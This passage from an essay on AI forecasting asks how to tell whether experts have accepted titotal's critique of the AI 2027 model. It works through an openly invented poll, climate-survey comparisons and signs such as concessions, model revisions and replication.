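Suppose that pollsters put the statement about titotal's critique to 1,000 people, with these invented results:

| Group | Agree | Disagree | No view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning researchers | 210 | 30 | 360 |
| Economists | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Professional forecasters | 55 | 30 | 15 |
| AI company staff | 35 | 45 | 20 |

Suppose also that 40 of the 1,000 have read both the model's write-up and the critique, and that 38 of them agree with the statement. Whether "experts" have accepted the refutation then depends on who counts and where the bar is:

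| Who counts | Agreement | 50% bar | 80% bar | 95% bar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 39% | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Everyone with a view | 77% | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| Researchers and economists with a view | 88% | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| Company staff with a view | 44% | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| People who have read both documents | 95% | Passes | Passes | Passes |

Using the same poll, a critic could accurately report that 95% of informed experts accept the refutation, and a defender of AI 2027 could accurately report that only 39% of experts do.

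The results of climate polls also depend on which scientists are included. When Peter Doran and Maggie Kendall Zimmerman surveyed 3,146 earth scientists in 2009, 82% agreed that human activity was a significant cause of changing temperatures. Among the 77 who were actively publishing climate research, 97% agreed. It was reasonable to give more weight to the 77, because they studied the question being asked. Building AI models is less clearly a qualification for forecasting AGI, and few of Grace's respondents had thought much about forecasting it.

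People disagree about who counts as an expert, even when they write down a definition. In Manifold's *Will AGI create a consensus among experts*, traders bet on whether, a year after AGI arrives, there will be an agreed plan for developing AI safely. The market's creator requires agreement from 90% of leading AI developers and also wants to count the opinions of the AIs that helped build the most capable systems. He plans to ask three AIs whether this threshold has been met and to check their answers against what human experts are saying.

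People who have read both sides are the best group to ask whether an argument works. But 40 people is a small sample. If only 88% of all such readers agreed, a random sample of 40 would still have about a one in eight chance of showing at least 95% agreement. People who read a long critique may also have already disliked the forecast.

Requiring 95% agreement makes sense for facts that scientists never expect to revise, but it is too strict for deciding whether to stop relying on a forecasting model. A majority is not enough if most of the people in it haven't read the argument. A reasonable standard for general acceptance would be agreement from 80% of the people who have read both sides, and from more than half of those with a view in each major group. The invented poll would not meet this standard because of the AI company staff. A fair summary of the poll would be that most informed readers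 accept the refutation and that AI company staff are divided.

### Signs of acceptance short of a consensus

A poll isn't needed to see whether a criticism has changed what forecasters do. A correction has spread when people who had no part in the dispute stop using the mistaken claim. An author's concession is strong evidence about the point conceded, but other people may not hear of it. For example, Armstrong and Sotala admitted that their comparison of experts with non-experts rested on a mistake, but Sarma and colleagues still repeated it.

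A change to another forecaster's model is therefore a better sign of acceptance than a concession alone, provided it is to the part that the critic attacked. Lifland's next model left out the RE-Bench step but kept the superexponential curve, so titotal evidently persuaded him to give up only the first. A new forecast date is much weaker evidence, because forecasters also change their dates when companies release better AI.

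If someone unconnected to the critic repeats the calculation and gets the same result, the finding no longer depends on the critic's competence alone. Replication shows that the finding is right, but it doesn't show that experts know about it. Experts who agree that a result is correct can still disagree about how much it matters.

The most useful sign may be agreement between informed opponents. Mowshowitz and titotal, for example, both thought that AI 2027's list of gaps was largely guesswork. titotal and Lifland agreed that the code was wrong but disagreed about whether growth would speed up. A judge can list such points of agreement for any forecast whose critics and defenders have answered each other in detail. For AI 2027, these points show that people on both sides accept specific faults in the original model, but not that experts have rejected the possibility of AGI within a few years.
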